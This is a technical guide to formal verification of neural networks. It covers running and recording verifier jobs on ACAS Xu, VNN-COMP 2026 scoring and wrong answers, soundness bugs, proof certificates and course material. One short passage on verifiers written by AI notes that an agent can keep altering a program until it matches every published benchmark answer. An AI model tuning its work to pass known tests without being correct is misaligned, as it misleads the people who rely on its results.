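The configuration starts with plain CROWN bounds, which are quick to compute, and a simple rule that splits the widest input range. If an instance is still unsolved after 20 seconds, the tool switches to the tighter α-CROWN bounds, which take more computation, and to a rule that also considers how strongly each input affects the output.

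Before splitting, the tool runs a gradient attack from 10,000 random starting points. A network with about 13,000 parameters can process thousands of inputs together, but this attack would take far too long on a large image network. After 80 seconds of splitting, the tool attacks again, because an unresolved instance may have a counterexample that the first attack missed.

The delays of 20 and 80 seconds suit a limit of about two minutes. If a user lowers the limit to 15 seconds but keeps these delays, the tool will stop before it computes the tighter bounds or runs the second attack. The setting for how the tool combines conditions on several outputs depends on the sign of the scores. MathWorks changed it from "max" to "min" because its networks have negated outputs.

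### Step 4: run the verifier and read the output

Property 6 applies to network 1_1. MathWorks summarises it as a requirement to keep advising clear of conflict when the aircraft are more than 12,000 feet apart, but the actual input set is much narrower. The intruder must fly within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the drone's and lie at least 40 degrees to the left or right of the drone's nose, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder 13,000 feet straight ahead.

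The input set consists of two boxes because the intruder may be on either side. The MATLAB command takes the ONNX file, the limits of both boxes, the required advisory for each, the number of advisories and the options. MathWorks' own method printed "verified" for this property, and the company reports that α,β-CROWN agreed. The competition's term for this result is "unsat".

Other tools report results differently. The Python interface that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". NNV returns 1 if the property holds, 0 if it found a violation and 2 if it could not decide. The 0 is easy to misread, because many programs return 0 to signal success. If the result is 2, VeriVITAL recommends running NNV again with exact star sets, which takes longer but can determine whether the property holds.

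NNV can also print the range of each score. According to VeriVITAL's tutorial, property 3 holds if the lowest possible clear-of-conflict score is above the highest possible score of every other advisory. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the lowest clear-of-conflict score only has to be above the highest possible score of one other advisory to rule out clear of conflict.

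From a command line, the same kind of job takes a single instruction. CAISAR passes α,β-CROWN a network, a property, a time limit and a choice of processor. For Marabou, Isac gives a command of this form:

```
./Marabou network.onnx property.vnnlib --snc --num-workers 8
```

The last two options split the problem among eight parallel workers. To get a checkable proof from Marabou, a user adds `--prove-unsat` instead, since that option does not work with `--snc`.

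For a batch of small instances, starting the tool can take longer than the proofs. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds of overhead per start for α,β-CROWN, or 17 minutes for 186 separate starts. A script that loops over the networks in one session, like the one in VeriVITAL's tutorial, avoids most of this overhead.

### Step 5: record the run

A reader who wants to repeat the result needs the exact files and settings. For property 6, a record might look like this, with the user filling in the parts in angle brackets:

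```
network:     ACASXU_run2a_1_1_batch_2000.onnx, <hash>
property:    prop_6.vnnlib, <hash>
scaling:     <means and ranges for inputs and outputs>
verifier:    alpha-beta-CROWN <commit>, auto_LiRPA <version>
options:     acasxu.yaml, <hash>, random seed <number>
hardware:    <processor, graphics processor, memory>
time limit:  116 s, not counting start-up
outcome:     unsat after <seconds>, on <date>
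```

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. It changes if even one weight changes, while a file name can stay the same after retraining. A commit identifies one exact state of a program's source code. Version numbers may not be precise enough for research tools that change every week, and an options file written for one version may not work with the next. ADA Research, which maintains the training library CTRAIN, therefore specifies the α,β-CROWN commit it uses, a matching set of default options, and version 0.7.0 of the auto_LiRPA library.

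The record should state what the time limit measures. The competition subtracts each tool's start-up time, while MathWorks' own method limits the rounds of splitting (150 by default) rather than the seconds. MathWorks also warns that its search for counterexamples is partly random, so the totals can change between runs. A proof that took 110 seconds of a 116-second limit may well time out on a slightly slower machine.

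If someone added layers to the network for the verification, the record should include the original file and the script that changed it. In its example, MathWorks adds a layer for property 1 because its robustness function can only check which output is highest. The layer has two outputs, one equal to 1,500 minus the clear-of-conflict score and the other always zero. Property 1 holds if the first never falls below the second.

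### Verifying again after retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights, so every property needs a new run after retraining, even if the network's accuracy has not changed. The property files may also need updating, because many training scripts recompute the means and ranges from the new data. If the mean distance rose from 19,791 to 21,000 feet, a limit of 0.6 would mean 57,157 feet instead of 55,948, and the new proof would not cover distances between those two values.

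It makes sense to run the new networks on the 47 saved counterexamples first, which takes only a moment. Any input that still violates its property shows that the property fails, so that instance doesn't need a full run. If an input no longer violates its property, the instance still needs a full run, because retraining may only have moved the failure to a nearby input.

For ACAS Xu, repeating everything takes six hours at most. With larger networks, reusing earlier work can save time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) compares several ways to do this. One existing method, IVAN, begins with the case splits that succeeded on the old network. An equivalent method for input splitting would start from the final boxes of the previous run instead of one large box. The verifier computes new bounds for every box, so the result is sound as long as the boxes cover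 the whole input set. Old splits that suit the new network badly can only make the run slower.

The paper's method reuses the rules that a solver learns from contradictions, but only to check new properties or input ranges on an unchanged network. After retraining, these rules may be false. In the earlier example with a third node, the solver learned that nodes 1 and 2 cannot both be inactive while node 3 is active. If retraining changed node 3's input from x1 − 0.5 to x1 + 0.2, the input (−0.1, 0) would produce that combination. A solver that kept the old rule would skip this input and could report a false proof.

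A recorded bound can also be useful after retraining. Suppose the old run proved that the clear-of-conflict score never exceeds 1,400. If a second proof shows that retraining changed the score by at most 50 anywhere in the input set, property 1 still holds. But the second proof has to compare two networks, and it may take longer than repeating the first.

### When a run fails

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
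|---|---|---|
| Unsupported layer | An error while the tool loads the network | Export with fixed array sizes, rewrite the layer using supported operations, or change tools; then repeat step 1 |
| Memory exhausted | The run stops with an out-of-memory message | Reduce the batch size, or use a machine with more memory |
| No progress | The number of open cases keeps growing, and the proven share of the input set hardly changes | Try tighter bounds or another splitting rule, then a smaller input set |
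| Sign of the output reversed | "Sat" within seconds, with a counterexample for which the network gives the right advice | Run a known encounter through the exported file, then correct the network or the property |
| Wrong class label | "Violated" for the whole input set | Run the network on an input from the middle of the set and compare its decision with the label |
| Options from another version | An error about an unknown option, or results that differ from the record | Install the recorded versions |

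The property file can also cause loading errors. Agate, which came last in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities such as y > 2.5. Replacing this with y ≥ 2.5 is safe for a proof, because "unsat" then shows that y is always below 2.5. A "sat" result must be checked, because y may equal exactly 2.5 in the counterexample, which the original requirement allows.

If a single layer is too big for the graphics processor's memory, a smaller batch doesn't help, and the user needs a larger machine or a smaller network. For example, a layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 nodes has more than a billion weights, which take up about 4.3 GB before the verifier has computed any bounds.

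When a run seems stuck, the share of the input set already proven is a better guide than the worst remaining bound. MathWorks' example plots this share after every round. If it is still rising when the run ends, more time may be enough to get a result. For property 7, MathWorks raised the limit from 150 rounds to 500 and found a violation.

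## Checking the verifier's own answer

Replaying a counterexample takes about a second. But someone who relies on an "unsat" answer has to trust the verifier or look for other evidence, such as a second tool's answer, the verifier's record on problems with known answers, or a proof that a simpler program can check.

### Replaying a counterexample

Suppose a verifier reports that the small network violates the requirement y ≤ 1.9 at the input (1, 1). A few lines of Python can confirm this with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX networks:

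```python
import numpy as np
import onnxruntime as ort

net = ort.InferenceSession("small.onnx")
name = net.get_inputs()[0].name
x = np.array([1.0, 1.0], dtype=np.float32)
print(net.run(None, {name: x}))
```

The output is 2, so the violation is real. The user also has to check that every input lies within its limits, and rounding can push an input just outside them. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which is above an upper limit of 0.1.

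Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance, but this changed the problem. For example, a verifier can prove that the small network satisfies y ≤ 2, while another tool might return the counterexample x1 = 1.00001 and x2 = 1, where y = 2.00002. That input is outside the permitted range by 0.00001, but a competition with a tolerance could accept it. Ladner and colleagues point out that the organisers could then have to accept two contradictory answers as correct.

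In 2026 they dropped the tolerance on inputs. They ran every counterexample in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor, ignored the output the tool had reported, and sorted the results as follows.

| Result of the replay | Points for the tool | Effect on tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs within their limits, outputs break the requirement | 10 | They lose 150 points |
| Inputs within their limits, outputs within 0.0001 of breaking it | 10 | None |
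| Counterexample invalid or missing | −150 | None |

Under the middle row, contradictory answers can still earn points. For the requirement y ≤ 2, the input (1, 1) gives exactly 2, so a tool that reports a violation there gets 10 points even though the property is true. Something similar seems to have happened in the extended track. On the 50 instances of a cruise control benchmark, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one property was counted as both proven and violated.

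Fixing the software version makes the replay repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the replay can't settle cases extremely close to the limit. An engineer should also replay the counterexample in the software that runs in the product. If the output breaks the requirement by only 0.00003, the violation may appear in one program but not the other, which would still show that the network has no margin at that input.

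### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track. The percentages below are shares of the answers for which each tool gained or lost points.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Share of its answers | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 79% | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 3.4% | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
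| nnenum | 58 | 4.0% | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 0.6% | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0.4% | Image generation (cGAN) |
| CORA | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench |

The counts combine incorrect results with missing counterexamples, although these faults differ in severity. An unusable counterexample wastes some of the user's time, but a false proof may lead someone to deploy a faulty network.

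Most of Agate's penalties seem to be of the harmless kind. Its developer, David Shriver, describes a last-minute bug that made counterexamples invalid as they were prepared for output. This fits the safeNLP results, where 662 properties are false and Agate lost points on 661 instances. But the bug can't explain at least 14 of the penalised answers on three other benchmarks, because α,β-CROWN proved the properties in question, so no real counterexample existed.

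NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP are harder to interpret. The benchmark has 418 true properties and NeuralSAT proved 390 of them, so at most 28 of the penalties concern true properties. For the other 58 or more, it either reported a false proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the totals don't show which.

The other five tools, among them Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties, but a false proof can go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample. For example, the organisers credited SobolBox, which can't prove anything, with nine proofs on the image generation benchmark, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved eight each. α,β-CROWN therefore hadn't proved at least one of SobolBox's nine, which earned points because no tool had refuted it.

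### What SoundnessBench revealed

Developers can avoid this dependence on other tools by testing a verifier on properties they already know to be false. SoundnessBench does this for robustness, using 206 hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to misclassify these counterexamples by only a slim margin, because a large one would have made them easier for attacks to find. This aim conflicts with adversarial training on the surrounding inputs, and correcting a network on new attack inputs often made it misclassify earlier ones. They therefore reused the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds of training.

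Half of the instances have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance and found false proofs from three of them.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. These networks contained ten hidden counterexamples. When splitting on neurons, both tools reported all ten false properties as proven. When splitting inputs, α,β-CROWN reported seven and NeuralSAT four.

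Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which contained the bug. The code treated every window as moving by exactly its own width. When a network used a different step, the library returned unsound bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug, and both tools have adopted the fix. Before then, an engineer who checked an α,β-CROWN proof with NeuralSAT could have gotten the same wrong answer from both. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA.

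The third tool was the 2023 version of Marabou, which gave 29 false proofs on three networks, two of them small vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the fault lay in its connection to a part of Gurobi, but nobody has established the cause. The same version had reported proofs for every instance of the ViT benchmark in the 2023 competition, and those results also turned out to be unsound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could read the transformers.

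A test can only find bugs in the layers it uses. The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition contains two new networks with fully connected layers, convolutional layers and ReLUs, but no average pooling or transformers, so it would not have caught either of these bugs. Its counterexamples are also no longer well hidden, since α,β-CROWN found 45 in the 60 instances and Vibecheck found 39.

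### SAT ReLU

For SAT ReLU, the other benchmark with known answers, Edoardo Manino generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, then turned each into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses.

The construction resembles the hardness proof from the first section. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Take the clause "a or b or not c". It fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and one ReLU can detect this:

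ReLU(c − a − b)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all such terms from 1 gives an output y1 that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output, y2, has to rule out values between 0 and 1. It can sum, over all variables, the component Sälzer and Lange used to repair the hardness proof, with its sign reversed so that it is positive for every value in between. The verifier then searches for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

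The benchmark allows almost no imprecision in counterexamples. If a search stops at x = 0.999 instead of 1, y2 is at least 0.001, ten times the tolerance allowed in 2026. Such imprecision may explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties, which were all for formulas that have solutions, but false proofs would have produced the same totals.

The organisers did not yet use the known answers for scoring. Ladner and colleagues list that among their ideas for future editions.

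### Testing a verifier on one's own network

An engineer can make similar tests from any network. For example, the small network gives y = 1 on the input (0.5, 0.3). The requirement y ≤ 0.99 is therefore false for any input set that contains this point, and a verifier that returns "unsat" has a bug. The test works better with the tool's attack switched off, because the attack may otherwise find the counterexample before any of the bounding code runs. The test is most sensitive when the chosen point comes from a long attack and has nearly the highest output in the set, because even a slight error in the bounds can then produce a false proof.

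A verifier can also test the bounds it calculates for values inside the network. ACT does this by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values at each layer lie within the bounds. If a tool claimed that h1 in the small network never exceeds 1.5, the input (1, 1) would expose the error, since h1 is 2 for that input. The test can reveal a bug even when the final answer happens to be right, and it shows the developer which layer to examine.

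### Rounding and the deployed program

A correct proof about the mathematical function may still be wrong about the deployed program, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

because 16,777,217 has no exact 32-bit representation and rounds down. A graphics processor may add the terms of a sum in a different order from an ordinary processor, and optimised methods for convolution rearrange the calculation further. An ONNX file doesn't specify these details, so even a property that declares its numbers as float32 leaves some of the program's behaviour open.

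*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails in a program. The activation function SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1), and mathematically its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. A verifier that treats the numbers as exact could correctly prove that the output never falls, and the program would still violate that property.

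One remedy is to verify the program's code instead of the network file. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 examples, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible input. (A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion inputs. With two such numbers, a computer testing a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years.)

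On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the examples and the wrong answer for 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They had particular trouble with more than one layer at a time. Many lack full support for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but supplying explicit code for these functions barely helped. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools are not ready for this task, although most improved sharply after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

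For now, a safety margin is more practical. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2.5 and the verifier proves y ≤ 2.4. The deployed program then meets the requirement if rounding never changes its output by more than 0.1. Standard rounding-error analysis can provide such a limit. For a sum of 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever order they are added in. Later layers can amplify this error, so the analysis has to track it through the whole network.

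Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, usually requires a new proof. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, while in the 16-bit format BFloat16 they are about 0.008 apart. The engineer should verify the quantised weights and also allow for rounding during the calculation.

The verifier also rounds its calculations, and a bound that is slightly too low can make it report a false property as proven. PyRAT guards against this on ordinary processors. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the exact output may not contain the deployed program's output, however carefully they are calculated. They also show that someone can deliberately build a network that passes verification but behaves differently in use.

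### Proof certificates

Some verifiers can output their proof as a certificate that a separate program can check. For the small network and the requirement y ≤ 2.5, the certificate could consist of the three cases from the earlier proof, each with a few multipliers for the input limits.

| Case | What holds for y | Multipliers | Limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ ½x1 − ½x2 + 1 | ½ for x1 ≤ 1, ½ for −x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |
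| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1, 1 for x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = 2x1 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 | 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the formula for y is right in each one. It then multiplies the input limits by the given numbers, adds the products and compares the total with 2.5, all without searching. If a bug made the verifier write 1 instead of 2 in the last row, the terms would no longer match and the checker would reject the certificate. A faulty verifier can therefore waste time, but a correct checker won't accept a false proof from it.

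Marabou's certificates record how the solver split the problem and give multipliers that combine the constraints of each case into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022 and found that they worked for almost all the ACAS Xu problems they tried, with little extra running time. Their checker was an ordinary C++ program that could itself contain errors, so Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, where they could prove the checker correct.

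Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to a particular verifier and can't test most others. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, addresses this with a certificate that many branch-and-bound tools could produce. The certificate is a tree of choices between active and inactive nodes. It contains no multipliers, so the checker has to prove each final case itself.

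A proof that stores the multipliers is larger but faster to check. An ACAS Xu network needs about 1,500 constraints in the mixed-integer description. With one 8-byte multiplier per constraint, each case takes roughly 12 kilobytes, and a proof with a million cases takes roughly 12 gigabytes. Storing only the tree would take a few megabytes, but the checker would have to solve a million problems.

That could take far longer than the original proof. About half of the cases in such a search are final. Checking all the final cases from β-CROWN's two-minute runs on the CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier would take nearly three days on one machine at the speed of the older linear programming method. A checker could save time by reusing the slopes and multipliers that β-CROWN found.

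A certificate covers only the checker's representation of the network. If the checker took its description of average pooling from the same faulty library as the verifier, it would accept the same false proofs. The certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed product. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Verifiers written by AI

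These checks matter more when an AI agent has written the verifier, because there may be no one who understands all of the code. Vibecheck's clean record in 2026 is encouraging, but an agent can keep changing a program until it matches every published answer. Success on public benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that such a tool is correct than success on problems the agent has never seen.

Anyone can easily make new test problems by generating logical formulas and turning them into networks, or by using Zhou and colleagues' method to train networks with hidden counterexamples. The tests should include every type of layer that the engineer's own network uses.

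Certificates would help even more, because if a separate checker accepts the proof, it no longer matters who wrote the verifier or how carefully anyone reviewed it. People can concentrate on reviewing the checker, which is much shorter. They should write it themselves or use an existing one, because an agent that writes both programs may misunderstand a type of layer and make the same mistake in each.

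### Before accepting a verdict

1. **Replay every counterexample** in the product's own software. Check that the inputs are within their limits, and note by how much the output breaks the requirement.
2. **Find out which method produced an "unsat".** A search that found nothing and a statistical estimate may carry the same label as a proof.
3. **Give the verifier properties known to be false.** Use the installed version, the same settings apart from the attack, and networks with the same types of layer.
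4. **Confirm important proofs with a second tool** that doesn't share the first one's code for computing bounds.
5. **Compare the margin with the possible rounding error.** If the product uses a quantised network, verify that network.
6. **Check a certificate if the tool can produce one.**
7. **Attack the deployed program after the proof.** If the attack finds a valid counterexample, the program violates the property, whatever the verifier reported.

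## Teaching with verification tools

Most teaching material on neural network verification comes from the people who build the verifiers. It ranges from a conference workshop to a full university course. The most complete set of exercises is in Lemesle's *Formal verification of deep neural networks*, a four-part master's-level tutorial from CEA-List.

### CEA's tutorial

The first part uses a network with two ReLUs and two inputs between −1 and 1. Students write it as a Python function, check it against nine known values, and then write a small class that does arithmetic on intervals. Running the function on intervals gives an output range of −7 to 5. The true range is −3 to −1, so students can see how imprecise their tool is, even though it is sound.

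Lemesle (2023), in *Validation et certification (5/6)*, the slides for the same class, starts with a network that has no ReLUs and takes inputs between 0 and 1. Computing with intervals bounds its output y between −4.5 and 6. Substituting each formula into the next reduces y to 1.5x2, which lies between 0 and 1.5. The slide also includes the question of whether y > 0, which fails only because y is 0 when x2 = 0.

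In the second part, a network has to raise an alarm when a threat comes too close. It receives the threat's distance, speed and angle, each scaled to between 0 and 1. It has 27 ReLUs and is 99.9% accurate on test data. Students write rules such as "no alarm beyond a distance of 0.7" and try to prove them with Marabou, PyRAT and Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft. If a rule fails, they look for limits at which it holds. In a partly completed copy of the notebook online, PyRAT proved that the network always raises the alarm at distances below 0.2. The limit used in training was 0.3.

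The third part is about property 1 of ACAS Xu. PyRAT first returns "unknown" after a hundredth of a second. With input splitting, it proves the property in about three seconds, using 281 analyses. Students then write their own splitting routine and try to prove the property with fewer analyses.

For the last part, students receive 50 small pictures of clothes and five classifiers with accuracies from 72.3% to 90.5%. They measure local robustness at increasing radii and use AIMOS to test changes in brightness, rotation and blur. Then they choose one classifier and defend the choice. The most accurate one had ordinary training, while the least accurate had certified training, so students have to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness that can be proved.

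### Tutorials for particular audiences

VNN-COMP's organisers held a four-hour laboratory session at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 21 January 2026. According to the competition's website, the first half was talks and questions, and the last 90 minutes were practical. Two of the demonstrations have notebooks in Google Colab, which runs Python in a browser. In one, participants run verifiers on competition benchmarks. In the other, they create a network file and its properties and prepare them for submission. The session suits future competitors better than beginners, but a class can use the notebooks without installing anything.

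Isac's Marabou tutorial of July 2026 needs less preparation. Its worked example has two inputs between 1 and 2, and the task is to find out whether the output can equal −1. Encoded for the solver, the problem has 12 variables, seven equations and three ReLUs. Students can work out the answer themselves. The output is ReLU(−2f) + 2·ReLU(f) for a hidden value f, and this sum is never negative, so the solver should return "unsat". After two demonstrations, participants continue with exercises from a separate repository.

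Li and colleagues wrote their α,β-CROWN tutorial for control engineers who already know PyTorch. Every task has the same four steps: write the system as a PyTorch module, declare its inputs and outputs, state the constraints, and call the solver. The solver can prove a property, compute bounds or search for the best control action. A good class exercise is to limit the solver to one iteration, which gives the plain CROWN bounds, and then raise the iteration limit to see how much splitting improves them. The default time limit of 360 seconds is too long for a class, and one of the examples reduces it to 30.

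MathWorks' ACAS Xu examples, which the section on running a verification job followed, form a longer MATLAB project in which users explore the networks, verify the ten properties and then deploy the networks. MathWorks publishes the results with the code, so a teacher who sets the project as an assignment has to add questions.

### Textbooks and university courses

The standard introduction is Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). It explains how to turn networks into constraints for a solver and how to compute bounds on sets of inputs. The table of contents lists no exercises, so the book works best alongside a practical tutorial. It also suits independent study. For example, *Constrained-Based Verification* (2025) consists of notes by a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose adviser assigned the book for a research project.

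*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes from a master's course in Paris, is more theoretical. The notes define a logical language for network properties and show that an algorithm can decide every question in it for ReLU networks. They also cover transformers and recurrent networks. Some basic questions about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, have no general algorithm. Bollig aims to show what is possible in theory, not to give the fastest algorithms.

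Stanford's course on validating safety-critical systems has public assignments. Stanford's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* describes a course that begins with how to set up a validation problem, moves on to sampling methods and ends with an overview of formal ones. Stanford publishes four programming projects in the language Julia:

- a light introduction to falsification
- finding the most likely failure of a system
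- estimating the probability of failure
- estimating the volume of a reachable set

The projects use the course's own Julia package, not a verifier from the competition, but students may use any language and software for the final project. Stanford's *Final Project* requires them to describe a method, apply it to a problem and measure how well it works.

The textbook for the course is *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) announces a talk based on the book. The talk used an aircraft collision-avoidance system and required no verification experience. The course and book suit students who will work on whole vehicles or aircraft, but they cover less of how a neural network verifier works.

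### Which tool to use in class

| Tool | Installation | Hardware | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own interval class | None beyond Python | Any laptop | Students write all of it | A range, often very loose |
| SuperSimple | Python, with the auto_LiRPA library | Ordinary processor is enough | Minimal and well documented | "Sat", "unsat" or "unknown" |
| Marabou | One command for the Python version | Ordinary processor | Large, but the Python interface shows each constraint | "Sat" with values, or "unsat" |
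| PyRAT | Through CEA | Ordinary processor is enough | Closed | Verdict, bounds, share proven and number of analyses |
| α,β-CROWN | Python, with more to configure | Graphics processor helps | Large, with short tutorial scripts | "Verified", "falsified" or "unknown", or bounds |
| NNV | MATLAB and toolboxes | Mostly ordinary processor | MATLAB | 1, 0 or 2, and output ranges |

Marabou is the best first verifier for most classes. Students can build a network one equation at a time, so they see exactly what the solver receives. Isac describes the documentation of Marabou's Python interface as outdated, so the teacher should supply working examples.

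PyRAT's output is the most informative, because students can watch the proven share of the input set grow. But they can't read its code, and the free academic licence may not cover teaching. Z3 is useful mainly for contrast. It has no special methods for neural networks, and Lemesle warns that a harder property will probably hang the session.

Installation deserves more time than teachers may expect. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an experience report on trying several of these steps in a real project, describes the effort of installing the tools and connecting them to a network as substantial. In the online copy of CEA's notebook, neither Marabou nor Z3 ran, one because of a permission error and the other because its program wasn't found. A teacher can avoid these failures by preparing a single browser notebook and testing it on a student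 account.

### Reading SuperSimple

Most competition tools are now so complex that a student can't easily tell which part produced an answer. Konstantin Kaulen avoided this problem in SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues describe as well documented and meant partly for education.

The verifier runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops as soon as one of them proves or disproves the property. By following one property through these stages, a student can learn why a tool starts with the method that needs the least computation and see how a run ends in "unknown".

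The bounds come from auto_LiRPA, so students can't learn how CROWN works by reading SuperSimple alone. The average pooling bug described in the previous section was in auto_LiRPA, and nobody would have found it by reading SuperSimple. Adding input splitting is a natural project because it turns an "unknown" into a proof on many small networks and makes the verifier more like the winning tools.

### A four-session plan

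The plan below combines these materials. Each session takes about two hours and runs on an ordinary laptop or in a browser, without a graphics processor or a paid licence.

**Session 1: bounds by hand.** Students take the network from the first part of CEA's tutorial. After merging its last linear steps, they can write it as

y = ReLU(x2 − x1) + ½·ReLU(2x1 + x2 + 1) − 3.

They bound y in four ways, first on paper and then in Python.

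| Method | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Intervals on the original network, step by step | −7 to 5 |
| Intervals on the merged formula | −3 to 1 |
| A chord above each ReLU | At most 0 |
| Four cases, by the signs of the two ReLU inputs | At most −1, which is exact |

The second row usually surprises people, because the function hasn't changed and only the way of writing it has.

**Session 2: a first verifier.** Bollig gives a small network that looks as if it returns the larger of its two inputs:

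y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. Students first test all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10 and find that the output is always within 0.1 of the larger input. They then let both inputs range from 0 to 10 and use Marabou to check whether the output y always satisfies y ≤ 10.1.

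The expected answer is "sat". Marabou may return any of many counterexamples, and the worst is (10, 0), where y = 10.853. The failure occurs because the second ReLU receives −1 at that point and returns 0, so the output lacks a correction of −0.84 to the other terms. If students raise the limit to 10.9, the answer should be "unsat".

**Session 3: splitting.** Students write a loop that proves ACAS Xu property 1 by cutting the input set into boxes. They can use SuperSimple's bounds, or PyRAT if CEA permits it. The first attempt, on the whole set, should return "unknown". The number of boxes depends on the bounds and the splitting rule, so students can compare their count with 281 but don't have to match it.

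Students should also check that the volumes of their final boxes add up to the volume of the original set. The attempt in the online copy of CEA's notebook finished after only 19 analyses, compared with 281, because it left out most of the input set. It halved all five inputs at once, which produces 32 boxes, and kept only two of them, so the first split alone discarded fifteen sixteenths of the set.

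**Session 4: breaking a wrongly stated property.** Each group receives a requirement in words, a property file and the verdict "proven", and has to find an input that the words cover but the file doesn't. Three examples increase in difficulty:

1. The requirement is that Bollig's network never exceeds 10.1 for inputs up to 10, starting from zero. The file lets both inputs range from 1 to 10. "Unsat" is correct for the file, and (10, 0) breaks the requirement.
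2. The requirement for CEA's alarm network is that it raises no alarm at distances above 0.95. The sample formula in the notebook also restricts speed and angle to values above 0.95, so it covers only one four-hundredth of the intended inputs. A distance of 0.97 with a speed of 0.2 is one of the many cases left out.
3. The file for the alarm network's safe zone requires a speed that is below 0 and also at least 0. No number meets both conditions, yet PyRAT returned "True" for this formula in the online copy. If the tool reads "below" as "at most", the proof covers only threats that aren't moving.

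Groups then correct the files and run them again. The corrected first file returns "sat". The teacher should run corrected versions of the other two beforehand, because a correctly written property may still be false. If there is time, each group can write a flawed file and have another group find the flaw.

### Misunderstandings to correct

Students often take "verified" to mean "safe". The alarm network is a good example to discuss because a proof that it always raises the alarm below a distance of 0.2 doesn't show that 0.2 leaves enough time to react, or that the distance sensor works.

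Taking "unknown" to mean "false" is just as common, and software can encourage it. In CEA's notebook, the functions that call Z3 and Marabou return "True" if the output contains the word "unsat" and "False" otherwise, so a timeout or a program that isn't installed gives the same "False" as a counterexample. In the image exercise, the expected result for the ordinary classifier at the smallest radius is [1, 48, 1], which means one image proven, 48 unknown and one violated, in the order that Lemesle lists the categories. A student who counts every unknown as a failure would report 49 failures, although the tool found only one.

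A verifier proves local robustness for particular images, but another misconception among some students is that it can prove a whole image classifier robust. Even 50 successful proofs guarantee nothing about a new image. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* lists this lack of guarantees for unseen data among its main lessons.

The notebook also describes a perturbation radius of 1/255 as "1 pixel modified", but this radius lets every pixel change by up to one step of brightness. It labels the ACAS Xu distance in metres, although the limit of 55,947.691 is in feet. A teacher could leave both errors in place and ask students to find them.

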